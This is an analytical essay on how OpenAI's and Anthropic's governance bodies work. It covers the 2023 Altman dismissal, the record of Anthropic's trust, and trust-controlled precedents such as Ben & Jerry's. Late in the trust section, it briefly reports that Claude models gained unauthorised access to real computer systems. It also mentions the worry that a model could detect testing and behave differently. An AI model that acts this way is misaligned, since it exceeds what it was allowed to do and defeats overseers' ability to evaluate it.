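Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Most of his screenshots came from Murati, and he did not check her account with several of the people named in it. As far as he knew, no other director did either. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal.

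The board also made Murati interim chief executive without securing her lasting support. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and she later testified that he was "creating chaos" and at times deceived her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She still wanted him back, because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the board had not followed a process that people could trust.

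Sutskever's testimony calls for some caution. OpenAI's lawyer drew out Sutskever's criticisms of the process, and Sutskever thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he also still owned a stake worth about $7 billion in May 2026. But much of his testimony also reflected badly on him, and Murati's testimony supports his view of the process.

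The directors had reason to prepare in secret, since interviewing a dozen colleagues might have alerted Altman and given him time to organise against them. But that doesn't explain why they told staff so little after he had gone. They could have found a chief executive willing to stay and prepared a summary of their evidence for employees and Microsoft. Better preparation might not have saved the decision, since staff would still have had money at stake and a job offer from Microsoft, but it would have given the board a much better chance.

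### Were its reasons about safety?

The board's statement, the outside review and Toner's testimony all emphasise honesty and trust. Personal disputes may also have played a part. Altman had clashed with Toner over a paper she wrote that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director.

But three of the six complaints McCauley confirmed were about safety reviews, and another was about safety expertise on the board. Before the dismissal, the directors had considered several AI safety researchers for board seats, including Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board nearly three years later. Toner said that Altman helped deadlock the process and generally proposed people with commercial startup backgrounds.

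Some of the evidence on safety was second-hand. Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. The testimony does not show that the directors dismissed Altman to stop a particular dangerous model.

Honesty and safety are hard to separate in this case because the directors relied on Altman for much of what they knew about safety. McCauley testified that they did not trust the information they received enough "to make decisions in an informed way", according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. A board in that position cannot tell whether a product is safe. The review's finding is therefore compatible with a more modest safety motive, that the directors wanted a chief executive whose reports they could believe.

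### Did the dismissal backfire?

Fried and Reiter argue that the directors caused "double trouble" by endangering OpenAI's investors and setting back their own mission. Altman kept his job, most of the directors who had dismissed him left, and safety-minded researchers eventually quit to start competing companies. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that he was judging the result in retrospect, not accusing the directors of being bad people or doing the wrong thing.

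The episode endangered investors more than it did them lasting harm. The company could have collapsed, but it survived and became far more valuable. Fried and Reiter allow for this, writing that the directors harmed "or at least endangered" investors. They also accept that hurting investors need not count as failure if it advances the mission, so their argument depends mainly on the damage to safety.

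That part of the argument assumes that the dismissal caused the later departures. It may have hastened them, but Sutskever had wanted Altman gone long before the dismissal. He said he left in 2024 because he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she left after learning that the company would dissolve her team at the end of 2024. She also worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience, and this concern supports Fried and Reiter's argument.

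The argument also assumes that the directors were trying to protect safety. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may have had other motives, but reply that the damage followed regardless. If the directors mainly wanted honest reports from management, however, researchers' departures are an incomplete measure of failure. One would also need to know whether later boards got better information.

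The results of the dismissal should be compared with what would have happened if the directors had left Altman in place. They would have remained on a board that distrusted its chief executive and could not agree on new members. Their majority might not have lasted. Altman and Brockman had proposed removing D'Angelo in April 2023, and Toner suspected that they wanted him gone because he had become a more active overseer. After her paper appeared that October, Sutskever told Altman at one point that he would support removing Toner too.

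## What has Anthropic's trust done so far?

Between September 2023 and late October 2026, the trust elected three of Anthropic's directors and probably a fourth. The directors it chose were a majority of the serving board for less than six weeks. The trustees have not publicly clashed with the company, and outsiders know little about the advice they give it in private.

### Nine trustees in three years

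| Trustee | Field and main post | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health; Clinton Health Access Initiative | September 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Security and technology policy; RAND | September 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment; Alignment Research Center | September 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | International development; Evidence Action | September 2023 | January 2026 |
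| Zachary Robinson | Charity management; later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism | September 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security; Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs; Carnegie Endowment | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics; former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving |
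| Christopher Stubbs | Physics and astronomy; Harvard | October 2026 | Still serving |

The trust had all five trustees only for about its first three months. It had three from April 2024 to June 2025, and fell back to three twice in 2026. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the trust's record before the listing, wondered whether investors had voted to reduce the number of trustees. Zinner reports that the final prospectus still provides for five, with one place vacant, so apparently they had not.

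Three of the nine trustees left within eight months of joining. Cuéllar's departure was probably the least expected. When he joined, Anthropic said he would return to Stanford that summer to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme, but by August he was an Anthropic executive. Bahl and Robinson stayed for more than two years and, in the company's words, "concluded their terms".

All four directors credited to the trust joined Anthropic's board while the trust had three trustees. If a simple majority was enough to elect a director, two trustees could have chosen each of the four.

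### Late appointments and an empty seat

The trustees were slow to use their main power, appointing directors. The table shows when they could first fill each board seat and when a director took it.

| Seat | Trust's right began | Director | Joined | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2023 | Jay Kreps | May 2024 | At least 5 months |
| Second | July 2024 | Reed Hastings | May 2025 | 10 months |
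| Third | November 2024 | Chris Liddell (probably) | February 2026 | 15 months |
| Fourth | February 2026 | Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | 2 months |
| First again | May 2026 | None by late October | – | More than 5 months |

The trust could have had a majority of the board from November 2024, but Anthropic did not announce one until April 14, 2026, when Narasimhan joined. All four of the trust's seats were then full for 38 days, until Kreps stepped down on May 22.

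Some of this is excusable. Anthropic's original schedule allowed until May 2027 for the third seat, and the trust had its majority a year before that. Recruiting is also slow for a few part-time trustees. Shah and Fontaine each run another organisation, and Anthropic's own board needed a year to find the first trustees. A hasty choice could also do more damage than a vacancy, since an unsuitable director would vote on every board decision.

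The vacancy Kreps left is harder to excuse. By then, the trustees had been through the process several times, the company was preparing to go public, and the trust had lost its majority because of the vacancy. loops, who otherwise mostly describes the charter without judging the trustees, remarked that the trust "should really get on filling that vacant seat".

### Did the trust elect Liddell or Daniela Amodei?

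When Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed a majority of its board, the trust's appointees held four of the seven seats. Three of them were Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. Anthropic did not name the fourth, but it was either Liddell or Daniela Amodei, because the other two directors, Dario Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, held seats that belonged to other shareholders.

The answer matters because the trust is supposed to be independent of management. A majority that included the company's president would be much weaker evidence of that independence than a majority of outsiders.

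Kingston first assumed that Liddell held the seat, then decided that Daniela Amodei was more likely after a suggestion from Zach Stein-Perlman. The main evidence for this view is that Anthropic did not mention the trust when it announced Liddell's appointment, although it had for Kreps and Hastings. loops concludes by elimination that Liddell holds the seat, but this follows only if common shareholders elected both Amodeis.

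Anthropic does not settle the matter on the cover of its prospectus, which describes the Class T directors as a group and Daniela Amodei as the board's chair. Two other pieces of evidence favour Liddell:

- In January 2026, Shah thanked the departing trustees for their work on appointing directors and named only Kreps and Hastings.
- If Daniela Amodei had counted as the trust's choice in 2025, the trust would have had three of the five directors as soon as Hastings joined. Anthropic would then have had little reason to present the majority as new in April 2026.

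The disagreement may come from a change in the board's size. From November 2024, the trust was entitled to fill three of the board's five seats, and preferred shareholders could fill one. That left one for common shareholders, but both Amodeis were directors, so one of them must have held a seat that the trustees could have filled, whether or not the trustees had formally elected anyone to it. When the board grew to seven, common shareholders gained a second seat. Both Amodeis could then hold common shareholders' seats, and the trust could give its third seat to Liddell. Liddell has probably held that seat since February 2026, though nobody has confirmed it.

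### How the trustees work with the company

According to Anthropic, trustees advise the board and executives on critical decisions, particularly those about AI's risks and effects on society. In its announcements about Fontaine and Cuéllar, the company describes the role but doesn't say how often trustees meet or how many hours the work takes, so the description could fit anything from weekly meetings with executives to reading a report each quarter.

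Trustees meet management before they join. Anthropic quoted Fontaine as saying that conversations with Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the trust's team had persuaded him that the company took AI's implications seriously. Such meetings let a candidate ask hard questions, but they also let executives assess the candidate before the trustees vote.

The charter's notice rules may not cover an ordinary model release, but Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has filled some of the gap. It sets out which tests and safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. Under the version adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided whether a tested model could go ahead. They then had to send their decision and the supporting report to the board and the trust before proceeding.

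Before a model's public release, the trustees could see the case for releasing it. But the executives had already made the decision, and the policy did not require the trustees' approval.

The trustees also have a small public role. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's assessment of its progress toward its mission, ends with about two pages of commentary from the trust. Anthropic plans to publish the report annually, though Delaware law requires it to report to shareholders only every two years. The trustees could use a regular commentary to record disagreements, if they are willing to do so.

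### The change to the pause commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its commitment to pause the development of dangerous models. The trustees' views on this decision would be the most informative, because it involved the kind of conflict between caution and commercial success that Anthropic had cited as a reason for creating the trust.

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required the board to approve any changes after consulting the trust. If Anthropic followed the same procedure when it changed the policy in 2026, it consulted Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar, who had been a trustee for only about a month. Consultation would show only that the trustees knew about the change. It is unclear what they advised or whether any of them objected.

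Bahl and Robinson had left in January. Robinson said in Anthropic's announcement that he was impressed by how far the company's commitment to safety had endured as it grew. He said this before the change, so it doesn't show that he approved of it.

The trust's directors also lacked a majority. Before Liddell joined on February 13, the trust had elected two of the board's five members, Kreps and Hastings. Afterwards it had elected three of six, assuming that it chose Liddell. If the trust's directors had all opposed the change, they would have lost the vote three to two before Liddell joined. After he joined, they could have forced a tie, which the chief executive might have been able to break.

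The delay in filling the third seat could therefore have mattered. If the trustees had filled it soon after November 2024, their directors would have held three of the five seats and could have rejected the change together. But Kreps and Hastings may have supported the change, and a third director might have too.

### The limited release of Mythos

*Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) describes a letter from Anthropic's founders that accompanied the prospectus. In it, they reserve the option to move more slowly for safety's sake, even if that puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. As their own example of restraint, they cite a model that they at first kept from wide release because of its cyber capabilities. This is almost certainly Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

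The trustees are meant to advise on decisions like the limited release. If they encouraged it, that would be the clearest case so far of their influence on a launch. But in Vonk's account, the founders present it as the company's own restraint, which neither confirms nor rules out that the trustees pushed for it.

Even good evidence that the trustees encouraged the company to limit the release would not by itself show that they influenced the decision. Their support would have made little difference if executives had already decided to limit it. The trustees would have had real influence if executives had planned a normal launch and changed course after hearing from them. Establishing which happened requires an account of what the company intended before the trustees gave their view, preferably from more than one participant, since the company and the trustees both have an interest in making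 the trust look effective.

### Should the trust have an alignment specialist?

Christiano was the trustee best known for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Matheny had also worked on AI risk. Since they left, the trust has added experts in national security, law, economics and physics, but no one whose career has been in alignment.

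Kingston quoted an earlier comment by Stein-Perlman that it might be "quite concerning" if the trust had lost its two AI safety experts without replacing them and was also choosing directors from outside AI safety. Kingston thought the trust represented foreign policy and economic disruption well, but loss of control over AI less so. As a partial exception, he noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. The endorsement suggests that Bernanke takes the danger seriously, though it does not mean he could spot a weak safety test.

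Anthropic replies that its mission involves much more than technical research. When it announced Fontaine's appointment, it said that AI will reshape global health, international security and democratic institutions. It appointed Bernanke partly because the company studies how AI is changing the economy. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, called him a heavyweight addition to a structure that critics still question.

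The company's Public Benefit Report offers a way to test this reply, because it divides the mission into five goals. In shortened form, they are:

1. solving the technical problems of AI safety;
2. making AI safety a universal practice backed by law;
3. strengthening democracy and global stability;
4. expanding prosperity and human flourishing;
5. sharing AI's benefits with everyone.

Fontaine's background suits the third goal, Bernanke's the fourth and Shah's the fifth. Cuéllar, who co-led a California working group on advanced AI models, would have suited the second, but he has left the trust. No current trustee specializes in the first. Anthropic is right that the other fields matter to its mission, but by its own list the trust's largest gap is in technical safety. The prospectus also lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have.

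Trustees may not need to know much about alignment, because they choose directors and do not run safety tests. The directors they choose need judgment about evidence and risk, which people can acquire in other fields. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows how a company builds a case that a product is safe. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, and Daniela Amodei praised his record of following evidence even when it went against prevailing opinion, according to Kahn.

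These comparisons have limits. A drug company must satisfy a regulator that has its own specialists before it can sell a medicine, whereas Anthropic's board may be the last body to consider a model before release. Alignment researchers also worry that an AI model could detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which medicines do not do.

Trustees can get some of this knowledge from outside. After reporting in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, Anthropic planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The trustees could request similar help on other questions if they know enough to recognise when they need it and judge the answer. Having one alignment specialist among five trustees would make that easier, and nobody would have to leave because one seat is vacant.

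When Narasimhan joined, Shah, the trust's chair, said that the trust's role was to appoint directors who would ensure that Anthropic responsibly balanced its commitments to shareholders and to its mission. That description partly supports Mowshowitz's doubt that the trust is a body for AI safety. A former central banker is a natural trustee if that is the trust's role, but someone who wanted the trust mainly to prevent a catastrophe would be more worried than reassured by Shah's description.

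### Why the trustees' silence is hard to interpret

An effective trust might never have a public dispute with the company, because executives would consult the trustees early and drop plans the trustees would oppose. Outsiders usually don't see disagreements resolved this way.

The trustees might also agree with the executives. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and later ones joined after talking with the company. People who thought Anthropic's approach reckless would probably have declined the job or never received an offer. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence.

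A weak trust would also be quiet. Trustees who had other jobs, no alignment specialist among them and too few directors to win a board vote might raise objections in private, lose, and see no use in repeating them publicly. The late appointments fit this explanation best, but trustees who were happy with the board would also feel little urgency about changing it.

The departures provide little evidence of what the trust has done. Bahl and Robinson praised the company as they left, but they did so in the company's own announcement. Kreps stepped down voluntarily, so his exit is not evidence of whether the trustees would remove a director.

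Some evidence would help distinguish these explanations. Internal documents would show quiet influence if, for example, executives revised a launch plan after trustees objected. Records of objections that the board ignored would suggest weakness, especially if the trustees then re-elected the same directors. Agreement would be the best explanation if the trustees saw the important decisions in advance, had enough information to judge them, and supported them.

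Hardly any of this would normally become public. Speaking about OpenAI, nonprofit law specialist Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to disclose so little. Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit revealed the delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested, but Anthropic's trustees have not had to give comparable testimony.

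## What happened at other companies controlled by trusts, foundations or mission directors?

Anthropic's trust has a short record, so older companies offer better evidence of how such bodies fare over decades. The closest precedent is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors chose their own successors and had some powers over its owner, Unilever. The directors and Unilever settled their differences privately for 20 years, then fought in public. By early 2026, none of the independent directors remained. Trusts and foundations also control Hershey, Novo Nordisk, Patagonia and Bosch, but none of these companies asks outside investors to give up large profits for a mission.

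Fried and Reiter write about "mission guardians", who are not chosen by investors and can put a company's mission ahead of investors' returns. By their count, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have had both mission guardians and investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission.

### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and took it public in 1984. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought the company in 2000. To win the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual 11-member board on which it filled two seats and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors elected their own successors and could lose their seats only at the request of a majority of the independent directors.

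Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board had three narrower powers:

- **Social mission:** it had the main responsibility for preserving the company's "historical social mission". The agreement listed 11 priorities, including sustainability and opposition to a growth hormone used in dairy cows.
- **Brand:** it could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in ways that it reasonably judged to be against the brand's "essential integrity".
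- **Donations:** it divided the company's giving between the Ben & Jerry's Foundation and other causes.

These powers overlapped with Unilever's. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, which was an operational decision but would also have hurt the town. The independent directors objected, and by their account Unilever backed down. The directors considered suing Unilever at other times but never did in the first two decades. Fried and Reiter treat these years mainly as a quiet period before the failure. But if the directors' account of Waterbury is right, it is also evidence that guardians can protect a mission when the owner is willing to accept the cost.

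### The fight over sales in Israel

Avi Zinger had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s, and also sold it in the occupied West Bank. In July 2020 Ben & Jerry's board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Withdrawing only from the settlements was difficult because Israeli law bars companies from refusing to sell to people based on where they live.

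On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence at the end of 2022 but would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added the promise to stay against the independent directors' wishes, and they publicly disowned it the same day.

At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever shares. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a short period, while Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure isolates the effect of the boycott, because Unilever also published disappointing results that month and faced rising commodity costs. Its chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in 2022, but that followed both the dispute and a failed bid for a GSK business.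 A judge later dismissed a suit by investors who said Unilever should have told them about the boycott sooner, according to JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*.

Unilever stopped the boycott before it took effect. In June 2022 it settled a lawsuit by Zinger, whose licence the Ben & Jerry's directors had tried to end. The settlement gave him outright ownership of the Israeli business and the right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank indefinitely, under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

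### How the directors lost their seats

- **July 2022:** The independent directors sue Unilever over the transfer to Zinger.
- **December 2022:** They settle. Unilever promises $5 million for human rights groups and agrees to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers.
- **March 2024:** An arbitrator finds that Unilever reasonably rejected the groups Mittal chose. Unilever announces that it will spin off its ice cream brands.
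- **November 2024:** The directors sue again, accusing Unilever of blocking their statements on Gaza.
- **2025:** Ben & Jerry's chief executive leaves, and so does Greenfield. Unilever stops funding the foundation, which had received about $5 million a year.
- **December 2025:** Ben & Jerry's becomes part of the new Magnum Ice Cream Company. A retroactive nine-year term limit removes Mittal and two other directors.
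- **January 2026:** The remaining independent directors resign because they will not sign Magnum's code of conduct. Only the two company appointees are left.

The 2000 agreement let only the independent directors remove one another, but Magnum got around this by changing who was eligible to serve. The directors are contesting the new rules in court, so it is not yet clear whether Magnum had the right to impose them.

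On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). He held that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf, and he described the board's powers as "limited and outlined exhaustively" (quoted in Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). The directors may still challenge the eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed payments. Just Food reported that the judge also dropped Ben & Jerry's itself from the case at Magnum's request.

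The directors were responsible for protecting the mission but could not sue on the company's behalf to do it. Anthropic's trust has a similar weakness, because it apparently cannot sue the company's directors for balancing interests badly.

Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and announced plans to replace its foundation. *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that Cohen called the appointments improper, while a company spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement. The old foundation had joined the lawsuit earlier in the year after losing its funding, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. In July, Magnum evicted the foundation's three employees.

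Each side accuses the other of misconduct. A Unilever audit found conflicts of interest at the foundation (Alfred, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute*, 2026). The foundation disputes the audit and says earlier ones raised no such concerns (Reuters, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation may suspend operations after funding cut*, 2026). Magnum has called Mittal "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

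The dispute has not visibly hurt sales. Ben & Jerry's has more than $1 billion in revenue and grew 9% in the first nine months of 2026 (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*). Some of that growth may be due to a long European summer, which lifted Magnum's sales generally (Neerman, 2026, *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum*). The foundation expects to close at the end of the year, and Ben & Jerry's founders want to separate the brand from Magnum.

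### Hershey and Novo Nordisk depend on profits

The trust that controls the chocolate company Hershey uses the company's profits to fund a school. The trust has about 80% of the votes and picks every director. Fried and Reiter argue that the trustees would breach their duty if they chose directors who neglected profit, so the trustees' interests largely match those of other shareholders.

Hershey, which is controlled by a charitable trust, is an imperfect comparison. In July 2002 the trustees announced a plan to sell their controlling stake, and the company's shares jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because it might hurt the local community. He won an injunction, and the trustees abandoned the plan. In a 2008 article, the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders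 about $2.7 billion. The case also shows a risk of relying on attorneys general, as OpenAI's structure does, because voters' interests can influence how they supervise a charity.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. It aims to give the company a stable base and to support medical research and humanitarian causes. Most of these aims require money, so the foundation has a reason to want the company to be profitable.

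In October 2025 Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave after failing to agree with the Novo Nordisk Foundation on how far to change the board. The foundation's chair took over as chair of the company. The foundation was able to carry out its decision, unlike OpenAI's board when it fired Sam Altman in 2023. But investors and employees had much less reason to resist the foundation, because it wanted a faster response to commercial problems.

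### Patagonia and Bosch have no outside investors

In 2022 the family that owned Patagonia, an outdoor clothing company, gave all the voting shares to a noncharitable purpose trust, the same legal type as Anthropic's, and the rest to a nonprofit. At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the equity but has no control. A separate body of trustees has 93% of the votes, and the founder's descendants have the other 7%.

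Patagonia and Bosch show that a company can separate control from profit, but not whether that structure would survive a conflict with people who had invested billions of dollars. If Patagonia's trustees stopped selling a profitable jacket because making it polluted a river, the nonprofit would receive less money, but no investor would lose savings or be able to demand a new board.

| Company | Who controls it | Purpose of that control | Outside investors | Can investors remove the controller? |
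|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's, 2000–2025 | Unilever; independent directors on mission and brand | Protecting a social mission and the brand | Yes, through Unilever | Not under the 2000 agreement; Magnum's later rules are in dispute |
| Hershey | A charitable trust | Paying for a school | Yes | No |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation | Keeping the company stable; research and humanitarian grants | Yes | No |
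| Patagonia | A purpose trust | Keeping the company to its environmental aims | No | There are none |
| Bosch | A trustee body | Continuing the founder's aims | No; descendants keep a small stake | There are none |

### How foundation-owned companies perform

Foundations control many successful Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. Earlier research had found, surprisingly, that such companies were on average about as profitable as investor-owned ones. To find out why, Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. The companies did better financially when their foundations were more separate from company management, a separation Hansmann and Thomsen call "managerial distance".

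In a 2018 study of Danish companies, Thomsen and other colleagues found that foundation-owned companies also survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. Founders may be more likely to hand over businesses that are already stable to foundations, which could explain part of the difference.

Anthropic looks better on managerial distance than OpenAI, whose two boards largely overlap. But Hansmann and Thomsen measured financial results, and a body that is good at monitoring profits from a distance may still learn too late that an AI model is dangerous.

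The Danish results also do not transfer easily. Fried and Reiter draw on a distinction by Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg between companies that a nonprofit owns mainly for income and those it controls to keep them to a social mission. Novo Nordisk is in the first group and OpenAI is in the second. The first group's good record shows that a company can thrive without investors in control, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the controller wants to give up profit.

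### Can guardians do too much?

The usual criticism of mission guardians is that they will do too little, because the company needs investors, business partners and employees who own stock. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen but argue that guardians may also do too much. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended to measure, so a company cannot reward guardians for achieving it.
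2. Investors cannot replace guardians who misjudge what the mission requires.
3. Guardians may therefore pursue their own view of the mission in ways that hurt investors and also set the mission back.

They call this third outcome "Ben & Jerry's risk" and expect few other companies to install guardians whom investors cannot remove. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both founded AI companies after leaving OpenAI, and neither company adopted such a structure.

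Three companies are a very small sample, and the count depends on which companies qualify. Thomson Reuters, for example, has public investors and a special share that lets trustees use extra votes to protect the independence of its news. Trustees who blocked a generous takeover to protect that independence would be putting a mission ahead of investors' returns, although Fried and Reiter could reply that the conflict is mild because trustworthy news is good for business. Counting Thomson Reuters would change the record from two failures in three companies to two in four.

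The Ben & Jerry's case also supports a different reading, that the guardians had too little power. Sales in Israel continued because Unilever could override the directors. If the directors had been able to block the transfer to Zinger, his licence would have expired, and they would have hurt investors but got what they wanted. Fried and Reiter suggest in a footnote that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than succeeding. If they mainly wanted to take a stand, they did not fail completely, and they also won money for Palestinian farmers.

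Fried and Reiter are more convincing when they warn about vague missions. They argue that the boycott had nothing to do with Ben & Jerry's historical mission, which the company's charter describes as "nonpartisan". But the charter also commits the company to eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities", and a director could easily read that as covering the West Bank. The missions of Anthropic and OpenAI leave at least as much room for disagreement.

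Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, but he does not name the dispute or the side that hired him. His role is a reason for care where the paper interprets people's motives, especially because its account of the boycott relies heavily on Unilever's own legal briefs. Readers can check many of the facts in public court filings.

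The biggest difference between Ben & Jerry's and an AI company is how much harm a mistake could do. If Ben & Jerry's directors had done nothing, some shops would have kept selling ice cream. If an AI company's guardians do nothing, the company might release a model that helps someone start an epidemic. Needlessly delaying nine safe models could be justified if the same caution stopped a tenth that would have killed thousands of people. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians at AI companies could benefit society, but say they do not know whether OpenAI's are desirable overall.

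That is a better answer to the complaint about investors' losses than to the complaint that guardians defeat their own purpose. A delay that drives a company's researchers to a less careful competitor could cost investors money without making anyone safer.

Fried's advice to judge such structures over decades also applies to Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's first independent directors came from its old board, and their successors fought Unilever over the West Bank, which nobody would have expected in 2000. Anthropic's trust has changed faster, and most of its first trustees have already left.

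## Can these structures withstand commercial pressure?

Ordinary shareholders cannot elect a majority of the board at Anthropic or OpenAI, so both companies are well protected against shareholder pressure. The companies are much less protected against suppliers, key employees, rivals and investors whose money they still need, because these groups can apply pressure without voting. Anthropic has given up revenue several times, but in the clearest cases the directors chosen by the trust did not yet hold a majority of the board.

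### Investors who pay in stages

Startups usually raise money in rounds, so a company that runs low on cash has to go back to investors. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) explains that this gives investors influence beyond their votes and board seats. If existing investors refuse to join the next round, others may suspect a problem and offer worse terms. SoftBank put similar pressure on OpenAI in 2025 by making part of its investment depend on the company's restructuring.

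Weiss gives an example of why even guardians who care only about the public might give in. A startup depends on one investor and is nearly out of cash. A safety feature would add 10 units to its product's net value to society but make the product less profitable. The investor threatens to cut off funding unless the startup releases the product immediately without the feature. Losing the funding would close the startup.

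| Value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | What guardians do if nobody threatens them | What they do under the threat | Loss to society from the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing | Let the startup close | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release | Let the startup close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release | Release without the feature | 10 |

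In the last row, the guardians release the less safe product because doing so still does more good than letting the startup close. The investor cannot make them release something they consider harmful on balance, but can make them skip safety work on a product that would do more good than harm without it. Most disputes at an AI company are probably of this second kind, since few people there are likely to think their next model will do more harm than good.

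An investor's threat to withhold money works only if the company would have to close without it. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion of cash at Anthropic when it filed its prospectus, and Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion more from the listing and the private share sale. Nobody can shut Anthropic down soon by refusing to invest. OpenAI has postponed its listing and may be more exposed to such a threat.

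### Suppliers that also lend and invest

Anthropic has a lot of cash, but it also has large contractual commitments. Zinner puts them at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter. At that rate, the amount due within a year slightly exceeds a year's revenue, and the total equals about 13 years' revenue.

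The company's revenue had grown more than twelvefold in a year, so it may be able to afford these commitments, but that depends on continued growth. The board could delay one model for three months and easily cover the cost from cash, but to stop developing more capable models for five years, it would probably have to renegotiate many of the company's contracts first.

Some of the companies that Anthropic has to pay have also lent it money or bought its shares. The filing's exhibits, which Rijo examined, show how this works with three of them:

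- **Broadcom** agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, in place of cash for leased equipment. The interest is 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and it is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic left $10 billion of notes unpaid for three years, it would owe about $13.1 billion at the lower rate and $14.7 billion at the higher one.
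- **Google** can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets.
- **Amazon** provides money in stages that depend on milestones for computing capacity. Rijo also reports a 12% cap on its stake, but Zinner puts the stake at 14.6% after the listing, so the cap must have exceptions or have changed.

Google's terms show most clearly how a supplier could affect a safety decision without a vote. If Anthropic held back a model and missed a revenue target, it could lose Google's funding as well as the sales. The listing reduced this risk because Google bought about $10 billion of shares, which counted towards funding it had already promised, leaving only another $10 billion subject to conditions.

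Chips are harder to replace than money. Weiss points out that large technology companies often invest for strategic reasons, such as getting early access to a startup's technology or selling more of their own cloud services. A supplier with these aims may gain from a bigger model even if Anthropic's shares fall. Taking away the supplier's vote, as Anthropic has done with Class N stock, does not remove that incentive.

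Suppliers have limited leverage over Anthropic because it buys from several competing companies, and a supplier expecting tens of billions of dollars in payments has little reason to ruin its customer. Zinner notes that the existence of these contractual rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

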